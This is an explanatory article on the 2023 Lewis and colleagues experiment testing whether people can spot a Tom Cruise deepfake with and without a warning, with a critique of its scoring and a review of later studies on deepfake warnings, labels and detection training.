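# Deepfake detection with and without content warnings: the 2023 experiment by Lewis and colleagues

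## Why the experiment was run and how it was designed

A deepfake is a video, image or recording made or altered with deep learning so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that trains layered networks on large numbers of examples, in this case footage or recordings of the person. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science, reported in *The online information environment* (2022) that most of the thousands of deepfakes in existence were still pornographic, though others showed politicians, campaigners and the Queen. Videos that have only been slowed down or cut misleadingly with ordinary software are called shallowfakes.

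Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested whether ordinary viewers notice a good deepfake and whether warning them helps. The experiment involved about a thousand people in the UK and used a deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, people who saw the deepfake were no more likely to report something odd than people who saw only genuine clips. Of those who were warned, 21.6% picked out the deepfake and no other clip.

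"Warning" can mean three different notices. A general warning tells people that deepfakes exist, without pointing to any particular video. A set-level warning tells them that at least one video in a group is a deepfake, without saying which. An item label identifies a particular video or image as fake or AI-generated. Lewis and colleagues tested a set-level warning. Social media users would not normally see one, but it suits an experiment on detection because viewers still have to judge which videos are fake, whereas an item label gives the answer to anyone who trusts it.

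In The Independent's *Tom Cruise test shows people can’t detect fake videos*, Andrew Lewis said the aim of the study was to find out whether a warning is enough for an average internet user to spot the signs of a deepfake unaided. If it is, platforms can warn people and let them judge for themselves. Otherwise, people who want accurate beliefs about a video have to trust whoever labels it, and they may dismiss the labels as politically motivated.

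### What earlier experiments had found

The earlier research that the team built on gave mixed results, partly because each study used different videos and asked different questions about them. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (2021), Groh, Epstein and colleagues asked 15,016 participants in two online studies to tell authentic videos from deepfakes. People did better than chance and about as well as the leading detection program, though they made different mistakes. Lewis and colleagues put the accuracy of such programs at roughly 65% on videos found "in the wild". *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026), from the University of Florida, describes later research in which people and programs no longer performed equally. Programs reached up to 97% accuracy on still pictures of faces, where people failed, but people did better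 on video.

In a 2020 study, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed people a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. According to Lewis and colleagues, only half of the viewers recognised the statement as untrue. The Independent reports that 15% believed it, which would leave about a third who did neither.

The most relevant earlier result on warnings came from Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. In two online survey experiments, they informed some participants about deepfakes, which amounts to a general warning. The information did not make people better at spotting manipulated videos, but it made them more inclined to think that any video they watched was fake, even when it was real. Research on written misinformation had similarly found that general warnings can lower trust in true headlines as well as false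 ones, and that more specific warnings can reduce some of that damage. These findings gave Lewis and colleagues a reason to try a more specific warning.

Lewis and colleagues also saw a gap between some earlier experiments and ordinary browsing. Participants in those experiments knew that they would see a deepfake, or at least had to judge directly whether a video was fake, while someone scrolling through a feed gets no such prompt. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva later found, in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design*, that detection fell when fakes were rare, when clips were brief or of low quality, and when viewers had to divide their attention.

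### What a warning could do in theory

Before describing the experiment, Lewis and colleagues set out a small model of how a warning might help or harm. It rests on three quantities. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of fakes that viewers judge to be fake. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of genuine videos that they judge to be fake. The prior, *p*, is the probability that a viewer gives to a video being fake before watching it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a video really is fake once the viewer has judged it fake is

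P(fake | judged fake) = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

(The authors write the formula with the share of genuine videos that viewers correctly accept, which is 1 − *f*.)

As an invented example, suppose viewers catch 65% of fakes, wrongly reject 35% of genuine videos, and expect one video in five to be fake. A video they judge fake then has about a 32% chance of being fake. If they were guessing, with both rates at 50%, the chance would be 20%, the same as their expectation before watching. Suppose a warning makes everyone more suspicious, so that viewers catch 75% of fakes but wrongly reject 45% of genuine videos. The chance that a video they reject is really fake drops to 29%, even though they catch more fakes. Lewis and colleagues therefore call the net effect of a warning ambiguous, and a rise in the share of fakes caught is not enough to establish whether a warning has helped.

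The model fits the experiment only loosely. Lewis and colleagues wrote it for a platform that flags individual uploads and sometimes flags the wrong ones. In the model, the warning changes the two detection rates but not the prior. A warning about a set of videos also changes the prior. A viewer who thought that one video in a hundred was fake, and then learns that at least one of the next five is, has good reason to call more videos fake even if they are no better at spotting the signs. With the detection rates from the first example, that change of prior alone raises the chance that a rejected video is fake from about 2% to about 32%.

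### The Royal Society's commission

The experiment began as policy research. The Royal Society's report *The online information environment*, published in January 2022, deals mainly with scientific misinformation on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and 5G. The Society commissioned two surveys for the report, one by YouGov on public attitudes and one on whether people can detect deepfake video. It expected audio and video to become a larger part of the misinformation problem, and worried that convincing fakes would undermine trust in genuine footage.

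Lewis, a doctoral student in politics at Oxford, designed the survey with the Society. He worked at the Nuffield Centre for Experimental Social Sciences (CESS), whose ethics committee approved the study. Patrick Vu of Brown University analysed the data. Lewis and Vu co-authored the article with Raymond Duch, Lewis's supervisor, and Areeq Chowdhury, the Society's senior policy adviser and the project lead for the report. The Society commissioned the study and, according to University College Oxford's *Deepfake technology* (2022), also funded it. It employed Chowdhury and publishes *Royal Society Open Science*, the journal in which the article appeared, though the article was peer reviewed.

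The Independent covered the findings the week before the Society's report came out, well before peer review. It drew on a working paper that CESS circulated as *Do Content Warnings Help People Spot a Deepfake? Evidence from Two Experiments*. The authors expected to publish within a few months, but it took almost two years. The journal accepted the final version, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, on 15 November 2023 and published it twelve days later. The content had changed as well as the title. According to the 2022 report, the warning doubled the detection rate, a comparison that the article does not make.

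### The Cruise deepfake

The experiment used one of the Tom Cruise deepfakes by Chris Ume, a Belgian visual effects artist, that spread widely on TikTok in February 2021. Ume had already made a well-known deepfake of Kit Harington as Jon Snow, apologising for the last season of *Game of Thrones*. Fortune (2021) reported that people were praising the Cruise clips as among the most believable deepfakes yet, and the Royal Society described the one in the experiment as being of the highest quality published online.

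According to VICE, a fake of that quality took an excellent Cruise impersonator, several months of training the neural network, and then dozens of hours of Ume repairing errors frame by frame. VICE concluded that TikTok would not fill up with such fakes any time soon. By 2023, however, Lewis and colleagues were writing that people could make convincing deepfakes with publicly available programs.

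The experiment tested a single deepfake clip of Tom Cruise, who has one of the most recognisable faces in the world. The clip was close to the best that anyone could make in early 2021. Nothing Cruise appeared to say or do in it would have made a viewer suspicious by itself, so viewers would have had to spot the fake mostly from how he looked, moved and sounded.

### The procedure, step by step

The researchers recruited 1,093 people through Lucid Marketplace, a company that supplies survey participants balanced on key demographics. Participants had to be at least 18, live in the UK and consent to take part. They also had to pass an attention check, as the researchers had specified in a preregistered plan. They then watched a one-minute excerpt from an interview with Cruise, so that even people who hardly knew him would have some sense of his face, voice and mannerisms.

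After that came five short clips. The genuine ones were a mixture of media interviews and promotional material from public YouTube channels. In the article's account, the researchers assigned each participant at random to one of three groups:

| Group | People analysed | Clips | Warning | Question afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine-only group (C1) | 361 | Five genuine | None | Was anything out of the ordinary? |
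| Unwarned group (T1) | 354 | Four of the same genuine clips and the deepfake | None | Was anything out of the ordinary? |
| Warned group (T2) | 365 | The same five as T1 | At least one of the five is a deepfake | Which are fake? |

The group sizes add up to 1,080 because the researchers removed thirteen people who had seen the deepfake before, five from T1 and eight from T2. They removed nobody from C1 for this reason, which makes the groups slightly less comparable, but thirteen people out of 732 can hardly have changed the results much. The groups looked similar on the characteristics the survey measured. Participants were about 45 years old on average, roughly half were women, and around 36% had heard of deepfakes. None of the differences between C1 and the other two groups was statistically significant at the 5% level.

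Members of C1 and T1 watched the videos without being told what the study was about. Afterwards they answered a deliberately open question, quoted in the Royal Society's report as "Did anything about these videos strike you as being out of the ordinary?" Those who answered yes then identified the clip or clips and briefly explained why. If people notice the irregularities in a deepfake, more of them should answer yes in T1 than in C1.

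The wording has the advantage of not revealing that a clip may be fake, but a person can find a clip out of the ordinary for reasons unrelated to fakery, such as an odd joke or a strange camera angle. The setting, which Lewis and colleagues call natural, is only partly so, because few people in daily life watch an interview with Tom Cruise and then five more clips of him in a row, in a survey that has just checked whether they are paying attention.

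The members of T2 first read a short explanation of what deepfakes are. Lewis and colleagues then told them that five more videos of Cruise would follow, "at least one of which is a deepfake video". After watching all five, participants selected the clip or clips they believed to be fake. An answer counted as correct only if the participant selected the deepfake and no other video. At the end, the researchers told everyone who had seen the deepfake which clip it was.

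C1 and T1 differed in only one clip, so comparing them shows the effect of that clip. T1 and T2 watched the same five clips but differed in the warning, the question and the scoring, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the warning.

### Where the published accounts disagree

The Royal Society's 2022 report and the 2023 article describe the same study of 1,093 participants but give different accounts of its method. The report's appendix describes two experiments, one with a treatment and a control condition and one in which everyone followed the same protocol. The article describes a single experiment that randomly assigned participants to three arms. If participants were randomly assigned to T1 and T2, the two groups should be alike apart from chance differences, and any gap in their results beyond chance comes from what the researchers did differently. If the two experiments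 drew their participants separately, the gap could also reflect differences between the people in each group.

The article and the appendix also describe the order of the clips differently. According to the appendix, the order was randomised in the first experiment, so some people saw the deepfake first and some last, and the second experiment had a similar design. In the article, the deepfake always comes fourth. If so, every viewer had watched the interview and three genuine clips before seeing it. That might have made the deepfake easier to spot, because they had more to compare it with, or harder, if their attention was flagging. Either way, nobody could separate the effect of the clip from the effect of its position.

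The sources disagree about the wording of the warning. According to the appendix, participants learned that "one of the five videos" was a deepfake and had to identify "the video" they believed to be fake. The article has "at least one", as does a box elsewhere in the Society's own report, according to which participants could select more than one clip. The Oxford summaries also differ, with CESS giving one of the five and University College Oxford at least one. The wording matters because strict scoring marks a selection of two clips as wrong. That would be a misunderstanding of the task if participants knew there was exactly one fake, but those who had read "at least one" would be following the instructions.

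The Independent gave another version, in which viewers in the first experiment had to detect which video was false. In both the report and the article, only people who had received the warning were given this task. Readers who want to check the order of the clips and the exact wording can look in the videos, data and code that Lewis and colleagues have made public.

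## What the experiment found and what its numbers support

### Without a warning

Lewis and colleagues found that 34.1% of participants in the genuine-only group noticed something out of the ordinary about the videos, compared with 32.9% in the unwarned group, which saw the deepfake in place of one genuine clip. A very good fake did not raise the share of people who noticed something odd, and the slight drop was no more than chance would explain.

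The article gives two figures for the share of the unwarned group who reported something odd. The text and abstract give 32.9%, but the regression comparing the groups gives a difference of −2.2 percentage points, which implies 31.9%. The unwarned group had 354 people after the researchers removed five who had already seen the deepfake. No whole number of people out of 354 comes to 32.9%, but 118 out of the original 359 does. The lower figure fits 113 out of 354. The 32.9% is therefore probably left over from an earlier version of the data, and all five people removed had probably reported something odd. The conclusion is the same with either figure.

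The difference of −2.2 points has a standard error of 3.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −9 to +5 points. The experiment would probably have detected the effect if the deepfake had led an extra 10 in 100 viewers to report something odd, but an extra 3 or 4 in 100 would be consistent with the data.

Even a precise result would have been hard to interpret, because participants gave one answer for the whole set. Anyone who found a genuine clip strange would have answered yes whether or not they also noticed the deepfake. The deepfake also replaced a genuine clip that some viewers may have found odd. Strictly, the comparison shows only that people did not find the deepfake much odder than the clip it replaced.

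A third of the people who saw only genuine clips answered yes, so the question is a noisy measure of detection. The follow-up question, about which clip seemed odd, is more informative. In both groups, people most often picked the second clip, which was genuine. In the unwarned group, the deepfake was the next most common choice. Lewis and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that people do somewhat better than guessing. Some viewers evidently found the deepfake strange, but too few to show up in the overall comparison.

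### With a warning

Lewis and colleagues report the warned group's answers as percentages, from which it is possible to work out the number of people:

| Selection | People | Share of the warned group |
|---|---|---|
| The deepfake and nothing else | 79 | 21.6% |
| One genuine clip and nothing else | 122 | 33.4% |
| Two or more clips | 164 | 44.9% |

Under strict scoring, only the 79 people in the first row were correct. The other 286 all selected at least one genuine clip, as stated in the article's abstract. The introduction gives their share as "nearly half", which is too low because it covers only the people who chose several clips. Another third of the group chose a single genuine one.

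Of the 201 people who chose only one clip, 79 (39.3%) chose the deepfake. If they had picked one of the five clips at random, about 40 (20%) would have chosen it, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Lewis and colleagues emphasise that these participants were more likely to choose a genuine clip (60.7%) than the deepfake, but there were four genuine clips, and an average of about 15% of the participants chose each one.

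Some participants may have chosen the deepfake because it looked different from the other videos, rather than because they saw signs of fakery. It was a TikTok clip among interviews and promotional videos. The unwarned viewers' interest in the second clip shows that a genuine video can stand out too. To test this explanation, the researchers would have needed a warned group that saw a genuine TikTok-style clip in the same position.

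### What 21.6% means

Whether 21.6% is a poor score depends on the comparison, but it is well above what two kinds of random guessing would produce. If participants had guessed at random but chosen a single clip as often as they actually did, about 55% of the time, one in five of those guesses would have been right, for a score of 11%. Tossing a coin for each of the five clips would have got the whole set right only 3% of the time.

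Lewis and colleagues use another benchmark. They take an accuracy of 65% per video, roughly what leading detection programs achieve, and calculate the chance of judging five videos in a row correctly:

0.65⁵ ≈ 0.116, or 11.6%.

The warned group scored 21.6%, almost twice that. This corresponds to an accuracy of about 74% per video, since 0.736⁵ ≈ 0.216. On this interpretation, the participants did better than the programs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are hopeless at the task.

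But the 74% isn't a reliable estimate of their accuracy, because the calculation assumes that people judge each video independently and are equally good at recognising real and fake ones. If that were so, about 8% of participants would have selected nothing, 60% would have selected several clips and 11% would have selected a single clip that was genuine. In fact, everyone selected something, 45% selected several clips and 33% selected a single genuine one. People who know that a set contains a fake compare the clips, and many pick the most suspicious one.

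Accuracy per video is also misleading when four of five videos are genuine. Someone who picks one at random as the fake will average 68% accuracy, because even after a wrong pick, three genuine videos are still classified correctly. Guessing gives 50% in a test where half the videos are fake, so a score of 65% can be worse than guessing in one test and respectable in another.

### What strict scoring leaves out

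There is a case for strict scoring, because someone who selects all five clips hasn't distinguished the deepfake from the genuine ones, and a platform that wants people to judge for themselves needs them to accept genuine videos as well as reject fake ones. But strict scoring also marks a person wrong who was sure about the deepfake and had doubts about one other clip.

As a result, 21.6% is the lowest that the hit rate could be. If all 164 people who chose several clips included the deepfake, the hit rate was about 67%. The text of the article does not give the number who did. The following table shows what three different assumptions about those 164 people would imply:

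| Assumption about the 164 people | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All chose the deepfake and one genuine clip | 67% | 20% |
| All chose two clips at random | 40% | 26% |
| All chose two genuine clips | 22% | 31% |

In the first case, the participants were fairly good at telling the deepfake from the genuine clips. In the last, they did worse than chance, rejecting genuine clips more often than the fake. The last case is hard to believe, given how well the people who chose a single clip did. The truth is probably between the first two cases, and the public data should be enough to settle it.

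Several summaries count everyone who failed under strict scoring as having missed the deepfake. University College Oxford wrote that 78% of people could not spot it even with a warning. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, likewise described 78.4% as unable to identify the manipulated video correctly. Only the 33% who chose one genuine clip are known to have missed the deepfake. Another 45% may or may not have selected it.

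The same difficulty arises with any all-or-nothing score. Which? (2026), the UK consumer organisation, tested members of the public on a mix of real and fake videos and reported that 70% failed to identify all of them correctly. A person who is right about each video two times out of three will make at least one mistake in a set of three about 70% of the time, and more often in a longer set.

### Whether the warning helped

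The only comparison the team published of detection with and without a warning is in the abstract of the 2022 working paper. Detection rose from 10.7% without a warning to 21.6% with one, an increase that the authors called substantial. This suggests that a common summary of the experiment, that the warning barely improved detection, is wrong. The Royal Society rounded the figures to 11% and 22% and called the improvement significant, while The Independent reported 10% and 20%. The comparison doesn't appear in the abstract of the preprint that Lewis and colleagues posted under the article's title in October 2023, or in the article itself.

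Lewis and colleagues do not explain in the article why they dropped it, but there was good reason to. The 10.7% presumably comes from the follow-up question, the only point at which unwarned participants picked out a clip. Only people who had already said that something was out of the ordinary were asked that question. About two-thirds of the unwarned group had said that nothing was, so they had no chance to identify the deepfake. In the warned group, everyone selected at least one clip.

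This gives the warned group an advantage even if nobody can tell a deepfake from a genuine video. If the 113 unwarned people who answered yes had each picked one clip at random, about 6% of the whole unwarned group would have picked the deepfake. The corresponding figure for the warned group, calculated above, is 11%. Guessing alone could therefore account for nearly five of the eleven points between the two results.

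Some or all of the other six points may be a real effect of the warning. People who know that a fake is coming may watch the mouth and the edges of the face more closely. But the two groups also answered different questions. Someone who noticed a slight stiffness in the deepfake and a very strange joke in another clip might name the joke when asked what was out of the ordinary, and the deepfake when asked what was fake. Such answers would raise the warned group's score even if the warning hadn't helped anyone notice more.

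A cleaner experiment would show two groups the same clips and warn only one group beforehand. Afterwards, the researchers would tell everyone that at least one clip had been a deepfake and ask them to identify it. Any difference between the groups would then come from what people knew while watching.

Most of the warned group failed under strict scoring, but nobody knows how they would have done on the same question without the warning. Their low score therefore doesn't show that the warning "barely improved" detection. The true improvement could be close to zero or a doubling, and the published evidence suggests at least some improvement.

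Lewis and colleagues conclude that warnings do not enable people to look closer and see the irregularities for themselves, which goes further than the design allows. It is also a strange conclusion to draw from a reported doubling. According to University College Oxford, the working paper contained the same conclusion and contrasted warnings about deepfakes with prompts that do help people spot false text. Lewis was more careful when he told The Independent that a warning is not enough for the majority of people. The results for this clip support him if "enough" means being able to pick out the fake and accept everything else.

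### Who did better

Among the warned participants, age was the only characteristic associated with better detection after the researchers controlled for the others. Each additional ten years of age was associated with a 3.3 percentage point higher chance of a correct answer, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly one to six points. The fitted chance rises from about 14% at age 25 to 28% at 65. Age explains less than 2% of the variation between people.

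Without a warning, the relationship with age reversed, and younger people were more likely to report something out of the ordinary, by 5.3 percentage points for every ten years of age. People who had already heard of deepfakes were 11.6 points more likely to do so than those who had not. Lewis and colleagues checked whether these groups were noticing the deepfake or were more suspicious in general. Among people below the median age, about 44% of those who saw only genuine clips reported something odd, compared with about 42% of those who saw the deepfake. The younger participants were therefore suspicious of the videos in general.

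The evidence is less clear for people who had heard of deepfakes. They reported something odd 6.6 percentage points more often when a deepfake was present, with a 95% interval of about −6 to +19 points. Lewis and colleagues conclude that such people are no more likely to react to an actual deepfake, but the interval is wide enough to include a useful advantage.

The two findings on age may have the same explanation. Strict scoring penalises anyone who selects more than one clip. If younger people are quicker to find videos suspicious, they may have selected the deepfake as often as older people did but also selected a genuine clip more often. Older participants would then have scored higher because they selected fewer genuine clips, not because they were better at spotting the deepfake. This is a guess, because the article does not report the number of clips selected by age.

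Participants' confidence in their ability to detect deepfakes did not predict their success. Those with high confidence were right 23% of the time, compared with 21% for medium confidence and 22% for low confidence. The researchers also asked whether the choice of clip had been obvious. Those who found it obvious were right 18% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

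Lewis and colleagues found no association between detection and gender, familiarity with Cruise, skill with social media or earlier awareness of deepfakes. They also report no association with internet use, but this holds only after adjusting for the other characteristics. Without adjustment, heavy internet users were ten percentage points less likely to be right, a statistically significant gap. Adjustment reduces the gap to seven points, with a margin of error of ten. With only 365 people in the warned group, the study could easily have missed differences of this size between other kinds of participant.

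### Whether the warning spread suspicion

Lewis and colleagues suggest that the warning made people more sceptical of all the videos, including the genuine ones. Their evidence is that 45% of the warned group selected more than one clip when only one was fake. They call this evidence suggestive and advise policymakers to consider the loss of trust as a possible downside of warnings.

The suggestion is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding by Ternovski and colleagues that general warnings made people doubt real videos. But this experiment cannot test it, because the researchers did not ask an unwarned group which videos were fake, so we can't tell whether 45% is higher than it would be without a warning. The genuine-only group gives a rough idea of how odd people find ordinary clips, but people can find a video "out of the ordinary" without thinking it is fake.

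The task also encouraged multiple selections. The warning said "at least one", and a participant torn between two clips could improve the chance of catching the deepfake by selecting both. Someone can be unsure which clip is fake without having lost faith in video. The researchers did not ask whether participants trusted other videos less afterwards, which is what matters for the wider worry about public trust.

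Lewis and colleagues also cite the finding that people who had heard of deepfakes reported more oddities. This is a correlation in a group that received no warning. Hearing about deepfakes may make people suspicious, or suspicious people may be more likely to read about them.

### One deepfake of one actor

The article's confidence intervals reflect how much the results might vary with a different sample of people, but not with a different video. More than seven hundred people in this experiment watched the same deepfake. Better fakes are harder to detect, but showing this one to more people would not have revealed how much difference quality makes.

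The choice of actor probably helped viewers detect the deepfake. Participants rated their familiarity with Cruise at about seven out of ten on average, and all had just watched the introductory interview. Someone who sees a fake of a local councillor or a company's finance director will often have much less to compare it with. In the warned group, familiarity made no measurable difference to detection, but the interview may have reduced the differences in what participants knew.

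The Cruise clip's neutral content gave viewers little reason to want it to be true or false, which could have made the fake either harder or easier to detect than a political one. A fake politician who says something outrageous may give himself away, as the fake Obama did for some viewers in the study by Vaccari and Chadwick. But people may scrutinize a fake less when it confirms what they already believe. Lewis and colleagues cite research by Dobber and co-authors in which viewers tended to accept political deepfakes that matched their views.

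## Later experiments on deepfake warnings and labels

Lewis and colleagues collected one answer for each set of five clips, so their data don't show how many people recognised the Cruise deepfake. Other researchers have mostly asked about one video or image at a time, so they could separately count the fakes viewers caught and the genuine items viewers wrongly rejected.

### Detecting fakes with and without a direct question

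Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, tested people on real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. By 2024 they had run five preregistered experiments with 2,215 participants. In one, 302 people judged whether each video was fabricated. They recognised 72% of the deepfakes with computer-generated voices and judged 86% of the genuine videos to be real. In another, 200 people were given the same speeches but answered only an open question about what came to mind. They expressed suspicion about 32% of the deepfake videos and 6% of the genuine ones.

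People reported more than twice as many deepfakes when asked about them directly. Part of that gap probably comes from the question, since a person can notice a fake but write about the politics instead.

Lewis and colleagues found no sign that unwarned viewers reacted to the deepfake, but in answers to the open question in the later experiment, unwarned viewers were suspicious of fakes five times as often as of genuine videos. The difference may be due to their commenting on every video, or to the quality of the fakes. Groh and colleagues single out the Cruise clips as more realistic than ordinary deepfakes, though even those may contain errors, because Cruise has attached earlobes and the man in the deepfakes does not.

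Half of the people who got the open question first watched a crude fake in which a man's face and glasses visibly change, which works somewhat like a general warning. Watching it raised suspicion of fabricated speeches by 7.4 percentage points, just short of statistical significance, and of genuine ones by 6.3 points. Both figures include speeches that people read or heard without video. People became more suspicious but not clearly better at telling fabricated speeches from genuine ones, and Lewis and colleagues feared that their own warning had the same effect.

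A third experiment varied the base rate of fakes without telling its 1,006 participants. Some saw 20% fakes and others 80%. Those who saw more fakes were slightly less likely to call anything fake, and their detection rate for fakes was 5.8 percentage points lower. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva found the opposite, that people miss more fakes when fakes are rare, so the effect of the base rate is unsettled. But if the set-level warning in the Cruise experiment did make people suspicious, it probably did so by telling them about a fake, since seeing more fakes did not make people more suspicious in this experiment.

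In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed 195 adults aged 21 to 40 two genuine and two deepfake clips of public figures, and had them tick the cues they used to judge the clips. Participants recognised 72% of the deepfakes and accepted 79% of the genuine clips, and were equally confident about both. Judgments that combined what participants saw, heard and already knew were more accurate for genuine clips but not for deepfakes. This is weak evidence about which strategy to teach, because participants chose their own strategies and reported using all three kinds of cue in about 80% of their judgments of deepfakes.

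Accuracy varied more between individual cues. People who attended to the appearance of the face correctly identified 84% of deepfakes, compared with 48% for those who relied on production quality. Production quality would have been a tempting cue in the Cruise experiment, where only the fake came from TikTok.

### Video that a generator makes from scratch

The Cruise deepfake began with footage of a real performance by an impersonator. Current video generators can produce the whole scene, including the people, setting and camera movement, from a written prompt or a single still image. Many of these videos are not strictly deepfakes, because no real person appears in them. Viewers can compare a Cruise deepfake with what they know of Cruise, but they don't know what an invented stranger or a flood in an unnamed street should look like.

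*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of such material. In November 2025, 973 American adults watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them genuine and half generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) reported a smaller study in *Synthetic Realities*, which tested how well 87 people recognised fakes made in different ways. Viewers recognised 79% of clips that a generator had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had made from text alone. Each figure is based on six clips, and designers had picked the best of several attempts.

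In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used nine generators to create videos continuing from the first frame of real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Their reviewers recognised 69% of the clips from openly available generators as generated and 53% of those from commercial ones. The rate was lowest for Seedance 2.0, at 41%. The reviewers also mistook 23% of the real clips for generated ones, so they still judged Seedance clips to be generated more often than they did real clips.

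| Experiment | Fakes | Fakes recognised | Genuine clips accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues | Political speeches with computer-generated voices | 72% | 86% |
| Chen and Goh | Public figures speaking | 72% | 79% |
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday scenes, silent | 62% | 63% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Scenes generated from text, silent | 43% | 64% |
| Liang and colleagues | Crisis scenes generated from a real frame | 60% | 77% |

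The missing sound may explain much of the apparent decline in accuracy over time in the table. In an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, accuracy on political speeches fell from 86% to 64% when the researchers removed the sound and gave no subtitles. Xue and colleagues found similar accuracy with silent clips from much newer generators.

The rates in the everyday-scenes study are also close to those in the first section's invented example. If one video in five were fake, a video that these participants called fake would have only about a 30% chance of being fake. Many participants misjudged their own skill. The least accurate quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the most accurate quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Confidence was also a poor predictor of success in the Cruise experiment.

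Everyone in these studies knew that they were looking for fakes, so the results do not show whether a warning improves detection. At most 67% of the warned group can have selected the Cruise deepfake, less than the 72% that viewers achieved on ordinary deepfakes of politicians. In 2021, a fake that good took an artist weeks to make. Some generators now produce clips that most viewers miss even when they are looking for fakes.

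### Teaching people what to look for

Lewis and colleagues concluded that a warning does not help people see the irregularities in a deepfake. They had told participants what deepfakes are but not which irregularities to look for. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested whether telling people what to look for helps with still images. They randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to no lesson, then asked them to judge ten AI-generated images and five real ones.

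People without a lesson recognised 61.3% of the fakes. Written tips about merged fingers, glossy skin and impossible reflections raised this to 68.8%, and adding example pictures raised it to 74.3%. A game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work made no significant difference. The explanation most resembles what the warned group read in the Cruise experiment, and its failure fits the idea that knowing about fakes is not enough to spot them. The success of the illustrated tips qualifies the more pessimistic conclusion, because it shows that people can find more of the errors in at least some fakes if they know where to look. Even the people without a lesson knew that some images were fake, so the tips helped people who had, in effect, already been warned.

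Geissler and colleagues also conclude that the lessons did not reduce trust in real images, but their data do not establish this. Acceptance of real images was 84.0% without a lesson and 80.0% with the illustrated tips. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a gain of about one percentage point to a loss of nine, which is inconclusive under the researchers' own criteria.

A loss of four points would matter. If one image in five is fake, the formula in the first section gives a 49% chance that an image rejected by an untrained viewer is fake, and a 48% chance if the viewer has seen the illustrated tips. The trained viewer catches more fakes, but each rejection is no more reliable. Among the images that viewers accept, training reduces the share of fakes from about 10% to 7%.

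When the researchers tested 764 of the participants again two weeks later, those who had seen the illustrated tips did only five points better than those who had received no lesson, a difference that could be due to chance. A platform that relied on such tips would probably have to repeat them.

### Believing a label and ignoring the video

If viewers cannot spot fakes themselves, someone else can identify and label each one. The labels work only if viewers believe them and then stop treating the videos as evidence.

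*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting that he had taken a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some participants first read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". After watching, participants rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with "impossible to say" in the middle, and explained their answer.

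The table gives the share of participants in the second and third experiments who thought the person guilty and cited the video as a reason:

| Video | No warning | General warning | Item label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, genuine recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, genuine recording | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

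The item label had a large effect on how people responded to the deepfakes, but around half of those who saw it still relied on the video. In a control group that watched the bribery video with the incriminating words drowned out, only 10.4% relied on it.

Disbelief in the label explains only part of this. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the label agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still used the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the third experiment, 15 out of 30 did so. Many who accepted that the video was fake pointed to flaws in the picture or sound without mentioning the label, which suggests they wanted to see the evidence for themselves.

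The size of the remaining influence is harder to judge. In the first experiment, people who had accepted that the bribery video was fake gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, a little short of "maybe yes", whereas viewers of the unlabelled deepfake in the second averaged 2.14. The task may also have encouraged participants to rely on the video, because Carter is fictional and some may have treated the confession as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

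In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with an accusation instead of a confession. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in the UK read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman who claimed to have seen a local politician at the wheel. A label specific to the video said that the video had been flagged and that its content was likely to be false. The label lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed well above the ratings from people who had only read about the crash.

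The researchers also tried to make the witness less credible. In the first experiment they gave her a British or an Indian accent, expecting British participants to find the Indian accent less credible. Participants instead found that version more reliable and less likely to be fake, perhaps because they noticed synthetic speech more easily in an accent they knew well. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced her as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with convictions for fraud. The attack on her character lowered the guilt ratings, but the label had a smaller effect when she already looked untrustworthy, possibly because there was less influence left to remove. Even with both the label and the attack, the video had about half the effect of an unlabelled video with the respected doctor.

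The attack on the witness's character lowered guilt ratings without making participants more likely to think the video was a deepfake. If viewers had treated the fake as worthless, her character should not have mattered, because she never said the words. Many participants apparently still weighed them as her testimony. Spearing and colleagues suggest that labelling the video as fake leaves a gap in the story, because someone drove the car and the only person named as the driver is named in the video.

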